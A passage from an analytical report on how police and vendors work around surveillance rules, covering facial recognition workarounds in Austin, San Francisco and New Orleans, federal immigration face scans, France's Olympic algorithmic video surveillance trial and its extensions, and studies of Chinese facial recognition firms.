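| Outside searches of San Francisco number-plate data, 2025–26 | No, the records sought were in the strict one | Unclear | No, the results went elsewhere |
| Federal immigration agents' face scans | No, federal rules apply everywhere | No evidence | No, state limits do not generally bind them |
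| Local police with a federal face-scanning app | Possibly | No evidence | Possibly |

Austin is the strongest case. In June 2020 its city council banned facial recognition and barred city staff from using information obtained with it, unless the city manager approved an exception for imminent danger. MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post that Austin officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away that subscribed to Clearview AI. Austin officers emailed at least six explicit requests between May 2022 and January 2024. In the other seven cases, it was not clear that anyone in Austin had asked.

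One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin police passed his name around as someone who could help. A detective who wrote to him in December 2022 said he had been referred by the robbery unit. The emails don't prove that Austin police went to him because of the ban, since officers without their own software might ask a neighbouring department anyway. But a city the size of Austin could surely have bought a subscription if its council had allowed one. Officers acted on the results, and at least two of the men identified were awaiting trial in May 2024. One said he was innocent, while prosecutors pointed to other evidence, including a matching hand tattoo.

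The Austin department said that neither it nor the city had ever authorised the searches, and that it would review them for violations. Leander's police declined to comment. Clearview did not respond, but the arrangement seems to have been against its interests. The company forbade customers to share access, and in 2023 its chief executive told them it would restrict the export of results because sharing was hurting the business. The Leander officer apparently kept pasting results into emails.

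After San Francisco's 2019 ban, its police asked a regional intelligence centre and police in neighbouring Daly City for at least five facial recognition searches. None produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the city's ordinance and the department had not authorised them, but the department faced no consequences from the city. The searches came to light because San Francisco requires its police to report each year on their use of surveillance technology, while Austin's came out through records requests and leaks.

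Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, alleged that a more common workaround was for police to send wanted notices to other agencies, which could then run the photographs through their own software and send back a name. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Boudin's claim would be difficult to prove, because nobody has to ask for a search. Mike Sena, the director of the regional intelligence centre, said his staff did not want to make anyone break a policy but would not withhold a lead about a murder suspect.

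Sena's argument is the best defence of these exchanges. Police forces constantly share leads, and a detective who ignored the name of a likely murderer would be hard to defend. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reported that Massachusetts police similarly thought they could still use results from other agencies under their own bans. That may be right where a ban covers only a department's own searches, but it is wrong in Austin, where the council anticipated the problem and also banned the use of information from facial recognition searches.

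Eighteen documented searches in two cities is a small number, but it is a minimum, because police rarely mention facial recognition in their reports and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it. Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh councillor, called the city's 2020 ban "window dressing" because police there could still get results through the state. Pittsburgh's police say they do not use the technology.

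### A private camera network in New Orleans

The New Orleans case involves a private organisation rather than a neighbouring force. In 2022 the city council allowed police to use facial recognition in investigations of violent crime, but not to track people in public places. For each search, police had to send a still image to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Investigators complained that the process was slow and often found nothing. Police records showed one arrest from these searches between October 2022 and the spring of 2025.

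Meanwhile Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, was running Project NOLA, a non-profit network of about 5,000 cameras on private buildings, about 200 of which could recognise faces. When one matched a passer-by with Lagarde's list of wanted people, the system sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones. Project NOLA said its face recognition cameras had played a part in at least 34 arrests, as The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) reported. Nobody could verify the figure because the city kept no count. At least four people arrested with the cameras' help faced only non-violent charges, and police left all the cases out of their mandatory reports to the council.

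The New Orleans case is better described as regulatory arbitrage between the public and private rules of one city than as forum shopping, because police did not choose another jurisdiction. The cameras watched the same streets that the ordinance covered, but the ordinance restricted the police and not a private non-profit. The Orleans Parish district attorney, Jason Williams, saw nothing wrong with the arrangement and compared an alert from Lagarde to a call from a resident who sees a crime from her window. That comparison works for tips that police did not seek, but not for a 2024 phone theft in which a detective sent Lagarde images of the suspect and asked for help. Lagarde used facial recognition to find a possible name, police obtained an arrest warrant, and the cameras later spotted the man in the French Quarter.

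It is less certain whether the ordinance drove police to Project NOLA. Lagarde founded it in 2009, had been giving police footage for years, and paid for the new cameras with an $87,000 bequest. But the official route was so unproductive that officers had a clear incentive to use Project NOLA instead.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the automatic alerts in April 2025, after the newspaper had begun asking for records but before it published. Her department said it did not own, rely on or condone the use of AI systems linked to the cameras. Kirkpatrick supports live facial recognition but wants the city to run it, with a ban on identifying protesters. She told NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) that private enterprise could not be relied on to control privacy. Lagarde replied that his system was more accountable because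 the owners of the buildings could unplug the cameras, an option that people walking past do not have.

Lagarde said his staff still passed information to city police as "unsolicited" tips despite the pause. He also still sent matches to the Louisiana State Police and federal agencies, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The council considered an ordinance to expand police use, but its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025 for further study. The idea of a city-run network also stalled. Sarah Whittington of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Louisiana said people feared state or federal agencies would take it over for immigration enforcement. She concluded that the city had "defaulted to a private model".

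A lawsuit in Nevada could clarify how far police may rely on matches from private facial recognition systems. Reno police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched his face. In September 2026, the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works on wrongful convictions, took up his case (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*).

### Number-plate searches from outside

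An officer can take a copy of a photograph to any force that has face-search software, but a number-plate reader's record of where a car was on a particular evening exists only in the network whose cameras recorded it. If that network is in a jurisdiction with strict rules, an outside agency needs access to that jurisdiction's data to get the record.

San Francisco allowed its police to install 400 Flock cameras in 2024, according to American Community Media. California law restricts sharing plate data with agencies outside the state, and the state's attorney general has interpreted it as a ban on sharing with federal agencies too. In May 2026 the city's police audited their database and found 299 searches made over about a year on behalf of federal or out-of-state agencies, according to *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026). All came through the Northern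 California Regional Intelligence Center, which Sena runs. Police announced in June that they had cut off the center's access.

The outside agencies got around California's rule, but they were not forum shopping under this test. They used an intermediary inside California, the strict jurisdiction, and the result then left the state. The effect on a San Francisco driver is much the same, and arguably worse, since the driver cannot vote for the officials who end up with the data.

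Flock's design makes such requests easier, because agencies that join its network can open their cameras to one another. In August 2025 the Illinois Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, announced that an audit had found Flock giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data, in breach of state law. Flock acknowledged pilot projects with federal agencies and paused them. That month the Chicago suburb of Evanston moved to end its Flock contract, and Austin had let its contract lapse in June. In October 2025 California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for sharing plate data with police in other states. A Virginia law in force since July 2025 generally limits storage of plate data to 21 days and restricts who may receive it.

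### Federal agents and the local police who work for them

Federal immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to compare a person's face with government databases. According to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) does not let people decline a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years regardless of citizenship. State limits on police do not generally bind ICE agents, so those who use the app in Illinois have not picked a lenient state. They could use it under the same federal policy in Texas.

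Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security on 12 January 2026 over its wider immigration operation, arguing that the operation violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states, and that Congress had not authorised it. Their complaint describes the app's stored scans as effectively a biometric registry of people inside the country, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. The government moved to dismiss the case in March, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* lists it as ongoing. The department says its methods are constitutional and respect privacy.

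The case of local police is closer to forum shopping. Around 1,300 agencies take part in a federal scheme that lets their officers arrest immigrants on ICE's behalf during ordinary duties. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) describes a federal document about the ICE Task Force Module, an app for these officers that checks a face against more than 250 million government records. The app either tells the officer not to detain the person or gives a reference code for contacting ICE. According to the document, the app launched on 24 September 2025.

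An officer in a city with a ban could therefore work under two sets of rules, one as a city employee and the other as a federal deputy. How far the local ban still applies would depend on its wording, state law and the agreement with ICE. Some states, including Illinois, bar their police from joining the scheme. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project said it was unclear whether officers needed any suspicion before scanning someone. No evidence has emerged that a department joined to escape a facial recognition ban, and the wish to help with deportations is enough to explain why most joined.

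The federal government can also pay cities to change their practice. The Justice Department's $300 million Model Cities Initiative offers local governments money for police technology in return for cooperation on immigration and other priorities, according to *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026). New Orleans was short of money and considered applying, but announced on 31 August 2026 that it would not.

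## The French Olympic experiment as a testing ground

France changed its law to allow a temporary trial of algorithmic video surveillance, whereas Austin's police got round a ban by asking a neighbouring force for help. The French law, dated 19 May 2023, was written for the 2024 Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games, but the trial also covered concerts, football matches and a Christmas market.

The law required an evaluation, so the trial left an unusually full public record, much of it in the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee included members of parliament and independent experts as well as the police and transport services that used the software. France fits the argument about permissive testing grounds poorly, because its rules were strict and grew stricter at each stage of drafting. The trial therefore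 gives some idea of what vendors can gain even under tight limits.

### Cities and railways tried the software first

Nice, Marseille, Saint-Étienne and Valenciennes had all bought video analysis under "safe city" projects before the 2023 law. The national railway, SNCF, and the Paris transport operator, RATP, had set up their own programmes, mainly to spot abandoned luggage. Vendors sold to companies and public bodies while it was unclear what the law permitted. General data protection law applied, and in 2019 the CNIL had approved an SNCF trial of tools that followed people without biometric data. But no statute specifically allowed police to analyse live footage from street cameras.

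Two courts considered Marseille's contract for "intelligent" cameras, but neither said whether the software was legal. In June 2023 an administrative court refused to end the contract, partly because the work had hardly begun. An appeal court quashed that judgment in October 2024 because the contract had already counted as complete when the first court ruled.

In July 2022 the CNIL argued that only a specific law, passed after democratic debate, could make such cameras legitimate, and that they should not spread through uncoordinated local initiatives. The 2023 law therefore allowed a narrow trial but made most existing systems much harder to defend. In June 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the CNIL's finding against Veesion, a company whose software scans for shoplifting gestures. In another case the CNIL found that an algorithm monitoring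 school entrances had no legal basis, and the Conseil d'État rejected complaints about the CNIL's procedure and reasoning.

Some local authorities apparently carried on, and the committee received evidence that vendors who had lost the national tender were still offering them unlawful systems. The committee cited the department of Loire-Atlantique, which fitted the Saint-Nazaire bridge with analytical cameras in June 2023 and went to court when the prefecture objected.

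The law also stopped a trial that the transport operators SNCF and RATP had planned. They belonged to Prevent, a €13.3 million programme, 90% of it EU money, with partners in eight countries. Its software was meant to find an abandoned bag, link it to its owner and locate that person by features such as clothing colour and build. Article 10 of the 2023 law did not allow this kind of search, and it allowed only products the state had selected. Both operators cancelled their 2024 tests. The products went into the metros of Lisbon, Genoa and Barcelona and onto regional transport in Catalonia.

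Prevent probably doesn't meet the test for forum shopping, though it looks a little like it. The programme had partners in several countries from the start, so it may have planned to use the other cities anyway, and RATP and SNCF could not lawfully use the owner search in Paris. Still, French rules affected where Prevent's developers could try their product on passengers, and they went ahead without France.

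### An industrial aim as well as a security one

Officials expected the Games to draw more than 13 million spectators and require 22,000 private security guards a day, so software that could watch cameras for them was appealing.

According to the committee's history of the project, officials also wanted a legal framework for a French AI model that would be effective, ethical and attractive to French industry. The state's legacy programme for the Games included a measure to use security technology at the 2023 Rugby World Cup, the Games and later major sporting events "in France or abroad".

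This plan predated the crowd trouble at the Champions League final near Paris in May 2022, which gave it urgency. In 2020 the state signed a contract with the security industry that provided for a Games security budget. Officials then held talks until the summer of 2021, including with the CNIL's president, about obtaining French technology that respected individual freedoms. After the final, a government delegate and two Senate committees recommended a law.

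The French government's wish to see its own suppliers do well complicates the evaluation, although the wish is not improper and buying French may have made the software easier to control. Julie Mercier, head of the interior ministry's directorate for security companies, chaired the committee that steered the trial and was also entitled to a seat on the committee that assessed it. The rules allowed no other member of the steering committee to sit among the evaluators' user representatives.

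### What article 10 allowed

Article 10 let software analyse images from public security cameras in real time until 31 March 2025. Its only permitted purpose was to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety, because of their size or circumstances. The software could cover the venue, its surroundings and the transport that served it. A decree of August 2023 listed what it could look for:

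- abandoned objects;
- weapons;
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way;
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area, usually called an intrusion;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- sudden crowd movements;
- too many people in one place;
- the start of a fire.

Under these definitions, the software could flag a suitcase but not search for its owner, and police could not use it to search recorded footage for a suspect. The law banned facial recognition, other biometric techniques and automated links to other files of personal data. An alert could only draw someone's attention to a camera, and could not by itself justify a decision about a person or a prosecution. The public had a right to be told about the cameras in most circumstances, but no right to object.

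The procedure was equally centralised. The interior ministry chose the software and supervised its set-up on each site. A prefect, the state's representative in a department, then had to check that each use was proportionate and authorise it, for no more than a month. The police or transport operator also had to send the CNIL a commitment to comply with the law.

More than sixty deputies challenged the law, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). The Conseil, which can review statutes before they take effect, upheld article 10, citing safeguards that included the restriction to certain events, the time limit on each authorisation and the ban on facial recognition. It added that a prefect must end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply.

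### One tender and, in practice, one main product

Because the last decree came out only in October 2023 and time was short, the ministry ran one national tender instead of letting each city or operator choose a supplier. Five products went through two rounds of tests at the national metrology laboratory, on images that the ministry had made for the purpose. Technical quality counted for 60% of the score and price for 40%.

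The tender had three regional contracts and one for public transport. To get some variety, the ministry did not let any company come first in more than one region. Wintics won the Paris region and public transport, Videtics won the region that included Cannes, and ChapsVision won the rest of the country.

Officials designed the trial to compare suppliers, but it mostly evaluated Wintics because Cannes was the only place outside the Paris region that took part. The Paris police, RATP and SNCF all used Wintics, only Cannes used Videtics, and nobody used ChapsVision. By 6 January 2025 the ministry had committed about €886,000, with the transport operators and Cannes due to repay their shares.

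The ministry narrowed the trial in two other ways. The law permitted analysis of images from drones, but the ministry dropped it because the products were not mature enough. The ministry also ruled out software that keeps learning while in use. The committee thought these technical limits might have put off companies with more sophisticated products.

### What the software found

The first live use was at a Black Eyed Peas concert on 19 April 2024. By the end of December the software had run at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. The table gives the main results from the committee's report. Each operator decided for itself what counted as a useful alert, so the last column allows only a rough comparison.

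| Operator and period | What it looked for | Alerts | False alerts | Useful alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |
| SNCF, six events | Intrusion | 893 | 233 (26%) | Not given |
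| Paris police, Paralympics | Density, wrong way, fire, crowd movement | 431 | 45 (10%) | 55 |
| Cannes, film festival | Several uses | 37,194 | Not given | No field intervention |

Only 14 of RATP's 2,085 Olympic alerts mattered operationally, or about one in 150. Three-quarters of the alerts were technically correct, so software errors explain only a small part of the alerts that didn't matter. The committee distinguished false alerts from correct but useless ones, such as those for a maintenance worker on the tracks. SNCF's 270 alerts for abandoned objects included both kinds. Of these, 168 were false, often because the software had mistaken station furniture, puddles or reflections for luggage. Another 81 correctly identified cleaning equipment but were of no use, leaving 21 other alerts.

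Cannes had by far the worst ratio. Its 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms during the 13 days of the festival, or about two a minute, for a single officer per shift. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required sending anyone to the scene. Results improved later in the year, after the city chose cameras mounted lower, raised the alert threshold and worked more closely with Videtics. At the Christmas market, the software detected soldiers' rifles, which it had missed in May. The one alert that sent officers to the scene was for a blunt katana that someone had won at a funfair stall.

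Intrusion and wrong-way detection worked fairly well. Crowd density detection did too, except where cameras were too close to the crowd or the police had mounted them too high. Abandoned objects were difficult because the software could not recognise people, so it could not tell a bag's owner from a stranger standing beside it. Fire detection confused flames with flashing lights, shop signs and fountains at sunset. At Cannes the software mistook a kerb for a person who had fallen over.

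The committee considered it more serious that the software sometimes classed people who were sitting or standing still, notably homeless people, as abandoned objects. An officer who looks at the picture will see the mistake at once. But homeless people would still be checked more often than passengers who keep moving, even though the law's ban on facial recognition prevents the system from identifying them.

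These figures need some caution, even where they look precise. SNCF reported that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct, which implies about 685 correct intrusion alerts, but its total for six events over 56 days, presumably including the Olympics, is only 660. The Paris police produced no statistics for the Olympics because they felt their officers were not yet used enough to the software.

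The record is more reassuring on human control. The CNCDH had warned that officers might simply follow a machine's alerts, but RATP staff passed only 14 of 1,569 correct Olympic alerts to the control room, so they evidently did not treat every alert as an instruction. This is weak evidence about riskier tools, because an alert about a mop bucket is much easier to dismiss than one that identifies someone as wanted.

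### The events nobody counted

As with London's face scans, the alerts in the table don't show what the software missed. To find that out, people have to watch the same cameras and compare what they see with the alerts, or stage events and check whether the software detects them.

The software gave RATP 1,222 correct intrusion alerts during the Games, 79% of all its intrusion alerts. If the stations had 1,300 intrusions, it caught 94% of them, but if they had 3,000, it caught 41%. The 79% figure would be the same in either case, so it doesn't show whether the software caught most intrusions or missed most of them.

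The committee asked several times for checks on a sample of footage, but only some operators made any, and only occasionally. It would also have liked staff to test the software by leaving a bag or walking into a forbidden area on purpose. The operators blamed a lack of time and people. The committee accepted this explanation for crowd movements, which are hard to stage, but less readily for simpler events. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing venue east of Paris, the software detected two police patrols that had entered its detection area. The police checked whether any other patrol had gone there that day only after the committee asked. None had, so the software had missed no patrols, though there were only two to detect.

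SNCF compared its incident reports with the cameras and found no missed events of the kinds it was looking for. It also investigated a dangerous build-up of passengers at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 and concluded that none of the cameras set up to measure density could have seen it. That is a fair defence of the algorithm, but it also means the system as installed did not help with a real crowd problem during the Games.

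Thresholds made missed events even harder to detect. Operators often set them high to spare their staff false alerts. RATP set the software to report only very fast crowd movements and received no such alert during the Olympics. Nobody can say whether the crowds were calm or the setting was too strict.

### Why the Games were a poor test

Parliament had justified the trial by the exceptional risks of the Games, but the software was less useful then than at ordinary concerts and matches. It added less during the Games since police, soldiers, private guards, transport staff and volunteers were already present in large numbers. At the Yves-du-Manoir stadium, one camera covered a side entrance where police officers were already checking people. SNCF did not use the software in stations near the Stade de France because it had enough staff there to monitor them in person.

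Vaires-sur-Marne was the only place where the Paris police counted an intervention that they would not have made without the software. There, the software monitored a large closed area across the river that had no permanent patrols but that officers on bicycles could reach quickly. The police also used drones to check alerts. SNCF recorded three such interventions during the Olympics, one during the Paralympics and three at earlier events. The committee called the total extremely low for the money and equipment involved.

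Preparation was also poor. Operators had about four months before the Games to run their first tests. They adjusted the cameras in fine weather, but heavy rain then disrupted detection and forced them to switch some cameras off. Limiting the system to particular events made this worse, because a concert gave staff only a day or two to see what went wrong.

So the limits that protected the public also made the trial less informative. The committee saw real improvement over the year, but it came from better settings and more experienced staff, since the algorithms did not learn during the trial. Supporters of a longer trial can reasonably argue that a few days at a time were not enough to judge the software. Opponents can answer that more time would improve the settings but would not enable the software to tell a bag's owner from a stranger.

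### What operators valued

Transport operators found intrusion alerts the most useful. People on the tracks endanger themselves and stop trains, and SNCF has only a few dozen people to watch about 70,000 cameras. RATP said it had halved the time between an alert and its response. The Paris police thought the software complemented ordinary intrusion detectors, because staff could see what had set off the alarm before sending anyone.

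These benefits depended on having staff to monitor the alerts and respond to them. SNCF did not use the software in stations where no agent could arrive in time, because even a correct alert would have been useless there. The Paris police found it a burden to assign an officer to a separate screen during busy periods. Cannes wanted its civilian camera operators to do the monitoring, but the decree reserved it for municipal police officers.

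Operators disagreed about how much the software should show their staff. It identified what had been detected and on which camera, but did not outline the object on the screen. RATP would have liked an outline, while SNCF preferred its staff to examine the image without a hint. This was slower, but made staff less likely to see something only because the software had flagged it.

Overall, the committee judged the system's practical value limited but real. That seems right for detecting intrusions in large or poorly lit places with a patrol nearby. It is generous for detecting fires and falls, where the committee called the software's performance very clearly unsatisfactory.

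### What the vendors could take away

Wintics and Videtics got very little data from the trial. They had trained their algorithms beforehand on short video clips, and the software did not learn from the French cameras. The trial could have supplied more footage for training, but the law barred collecting it for that purpose.

The companies gained experience by using operators' reports of errors to improve the training of their algorithms, though only some of these updates reached the cameras in time for the Olympics. This feedback was valuable because laboratory results had not carried over well to real stations and streets. The same algorithm performed differently depending on camera height, light and weather, and generally did better in metro corridors than outdoors.

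RATP wanted to work directly with Wintics, for instance to simulate crowd movements, but thought the state's centralised arrangements hindered this. A vendor in a country with looser rules could have kept the footage, retrained the software and tried again the next day. Strict rules therefore reduced what the companies learned, which supports the premise that permissive places make better testing grounds. But the companies still learned something, and they could also tell buyers that the French state had selected their product for the Olympics. ChapsVision could say that it had won a contract, though nobody switched its software on under the trial.

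The stated aim of supplying events abroad shows that the state hoped for exports, but not that any followed. The decree did not require the committee to track the companies' sales.

### From March 2025 to the end of 2030

Article 10 expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament had tried to prolong the trial through a bill on transport security, but on 24 April the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the extension. It did so because the clause had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, according to a later submission by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). The ruling concerned legislative procedure and did not find fault with the software.

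The trial had no legal basis for almost a year. The law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps then revived it until the end of 2027. A supporter told the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that time had run short in 2024, including for video analysis. According to another document prepared for the Assemblée nationale, the lessons of 2024 would not fully carry over to 2030. The revived trial was also due to end about two years before the Winter Games, so this extension on its own could help the police prepare for the Games but not protect them.

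Parliament soon closed that gap. In the summer of 2026 it passed a broad law-and-order act known as RIPOST, whose article 50 extends the trial to the end of 2030. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the act on 14 August, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported, but struck out several provisions. The table compares the 2023 law with the text that negotiators from both houses agreed, as printed in the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 21 juillet 2026* (2026).

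| | Law of May 2023 | Agreed text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End date | 31 March 2025 | 31 December 2030 |
| Events covered | Sporting, recreational and cultural | The same, plus other "events" at particular risk |
| Other places | Surroundings and transport serving the event | Also buildings and public places on a list drawn up by the interior minister |
| Longest permit | One month | One month for events, renewable; three months, renewable, for listed places in exceptional circumstances; as long as the camera's own permit for listed places at permanent risk |
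| Facial recognition | Banned | Ban left unchanged |

The final law may not include the longest permits. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) describes permits of up to three months that prefects can renew for as long as the threat lasts, and does not mention any tied to the camera's own permit. Either version would allow almost permanent use in a listed place. The group added that the authorities had already interpreted "risk" broadly enough to cover Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain matches.

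The word "events" is also broader than the 2023 wording, which required the occasion to be sporting, recreational or cultural. Opposition deputies in the Assemblée nationale proposed an amendment to bar the software from political, trade union and protest gatherings, but the text agreed in July has no such exclusion. The software could therefore be used at a large demonstration, but only if the event were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence.

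### Was it a first step?

La Quadrature du Net calls the sequence a strategy of small steps, in which the government introduces the software as an experiment, then prolongs and widens it, and so avoids a proper debate about whether people want it. The committee was less critical of the trial it examined, concluding that the system, as it stood, did not infringe civil liberties in its design or use. It also discussed fears that the trial was a first step towards more intrusive tools, but held that whether to abandon the trial, prolong it or make it permanent was a political choice outside its remit.

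These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the committee assessed a system that ran for a few days or weeks at particular events. Its finding cannot be assumed to apply to a railway station or shopping centre where the software runs for months. When the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the 2023 law, it too relied on the restriction to certain events and the limits on duration, which parliament has since loosened. The council upheld most of the 2026 act, so the wider trial may well be constitutional, but that does not show that the evaluation supports it.

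The government's defenders make some good points. Parliament voted on every extension, and the constitutional court blocked the one that bypassed normal procedure. The ban on facial recognition has survived, and a parliamentary joint committee removed a proposal to add shoplifting software to the RIPOST bill. On the evidence so far, the trial has spread to more places and lasted longer, but the software has not gained the power to identify people.

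Even so, the extensions do not follow the results. If performance had driven them, one would expect parliament to have kept intrusion detection in large, thinly staffed places and dropped fire and fall detection, but it extended the whole trial. Some legislators also want to go further. A bill filed in the Senate on 12 May 2026 would extend algorithmic video surveillance to general use, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Étapes de lecture* (2026). Deputies have separately adopted a text for a trial of theft detection in shops until the end of 2027. Veesion, whose software the CNIL found unlawful, sells that kind of product.

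None of this proves that officials planned a permanent system in 2023. The CNIL pointed out at the time that no such plan was needed, because even an experimental deployment would help define the general role of these technologies. The RIPOST act also goes beyond video analysis. According to La Quadrature du Net, it lets the authorities keep number-plate data for a year and allows intelligence services to analyse car journeys by algorithm.

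The agreed text postpones the next evaluation report from 2027 to 2030. In September 2026 La Quadrature du Net was still asking which companies would supply the software for the new places and whether the government would reappoint the committee that had been so sceptical of the software's usefulness.

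## Testing grounds with few legal limits in China and the West Bank

The French trial gave Wintics and Videtics some experience and a well-known customer, but the law barred them from collecting its footage to train their software. A vendor that works for Chinese police, or for an army running checkpoints in occupied territory, faces far fewer legal limits. The people in front of the cameras have little chance of stopping a trial. Such places look like ideal testing grounds, but how much they add depends on what the vendor wants from a trial. It can gain four things:

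- data, meaning images of real people, sometimes with their names, that can train the software;
- engineering experience, such as learning to store and search video from thousands of cameras;
- public money, which pays for development work that the vendor can reuse in other products;
- a reputation for proven use, which reassures later buyers.

Strict rules need not reduce a vendor's revenue or reputation. The French state paid its suppliers, and in Europe an Olympic contract is probably a better recommendation than one with an authoritarian police force. Strict rules do reduce the data a vendor gains, because privacy law limits what it may keep and reuse. To a lesser extent they also reduce the experience it gains, since a vendor that can keep its footage finds faults faster.

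A single police contract usually brings all four gains at once, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. Two studies of Chinese facial recognition companies have tried to separate their effects.

### What police data did for Chinese companies

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tried to isolate the value of data. They identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition software, nearly the whole industry, and found that 1,095 had won at least one government contract from 2013 to 2019. They then counted the new products and major upgrades that each company had registered with the industry ministry, and used a text classifier to separate commercial products from those meant for government.

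In one contract in their data, from August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang, in the north-east, ordered a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images, which shows how many images a vendor could receive. A company can use such images to train an algorithm and then build it into a commercial product, such as one that tracks customers around a shop. Yang explained in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) that companies need not choose between government and commercial work, because the same algorithm serves both.

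The researchers compared each company's output before and after its first police contract. They called a contract data-rich if the local area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. Both kinds of contract brought money and a police customer, so the main difference between them should have been the amount of video.

Over three years, a data-rich contract led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce one, a 20% increase on the earlier level. It also led to about 2.9 more government products, a 52% increase. The plausible range for the commercial estimate is roughly 0.8 to 2.9, and at eighteen months the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

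The companies with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, so a simple comparison of output would mislead. But the two groups' output had moved in parallel during the two years before the contract, which suggests that the contract caused the later gap. The researchers also tested other explanations:

| Other explanation | How they tested it |
|---|---|
| Data-rich contracts paid more | Controlled for the contract's value |
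| Areas with more cameras were richer markets | Controlled for local GDP per person |
| The police wanted different work done | Controlled for the wording of the contract |
| The contract impressed other buyers | Looked only at companies whose parent had already won a government contract |
| The company had political connections | Left out Beijing and Shanghai, then left out contracts in the company's home province |
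| The company learned to manage large datasets | Controlled for the data-management software it had made before |

The effect held in every test. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, slides on an early version of the study, Bombardini (2021) credited it and a companion paper with first showing that government purchases of AI software have important effects on commercial development.

The other three gains still seem to matter more in total. Companies with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years, so only about a quarter of the roughly 7.7 extra products that followed a data-rich contract can be attributed to the richer data. This split is rough because data-scarce contracts came with some video too, and because companies may win their first police contract when they are already growing.

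A more important limit for the argument about permissive places is that the study compares areas with many cameras and areas with few, all under the same national law, so it does not measure what a vendor gains from looser rules. A well-equipped police force in a democracy could offer the same advantage if its contracts let the vendor keep the trained algorithm. The researchers also inferred access to data from the number of cameras and did not see which files any company received. The contracts predate China's 2021 law on personal information, which restricts the reuse of images from public cameras.

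### Protests, police purchases and exports

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied what drives police to buy AI. They compared police purchases in each area of China with 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. The reports came from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news articles.

Chinese police bought more facial recognition after unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, was associated with an increase of 0.2 standard deviations in purchases in the next quarter. A local economic shock could have caused both, so the researchers also used weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but should not otherwise affect software purchases. Local weather predicted unrest well only in combination with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China on the same day, so the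 method used both. It gave a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38.

The purchases appear to have reduced unrest. Weather that normally encourages unrest had about a quarter less effect in areas with one standard deviation more police facial recognition, and about half as much effect where police had also bought more cameras. Similar software bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no clear difference. Public protest therefore tended to bring more surveillance, which made further protest harder.

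Vendors also benefited. Companies whose first government contract came from police in an area with recent unrest released about ten more products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. About half were commercial. To test whether this was just the effect of working in a tense area, the researchers compared these companies with others whose first contract came from a different public body in equally restless areas. The police contractors still released about ten more products. Adjusting for company size and contract value reduced the gap to four, which was not statistically significant. The researchers consider that adjustment too strict, because the money is one way a contract helps a company. When they used weather to predict unrest, the adjusted gap was again about four, but statistically significant.

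The same comparison gives some support to the claim that products tested in permissive places are sold elsewhere. Companies with these police contracts were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting. But only 1% of them exported at all between 2014 and 2021, so the estimate is probably based on about a dozen companies. It also does not show that they sold abroad the same product they had supplied to Chinese police.

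Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe anyone's motives. They treated a police contract as political if it followed a quarter of above-average unrest, so their count must include some ordinary purchases. They also do not claim that repression is the main source of China's strength in AI.

The companies were selling to their own country's police, so none of this is forum shopping. Looser rules may still have helped them compete with foreign rivals, but the studies do not compare the companies with those rivals.

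### The policing platform in Xinjiang

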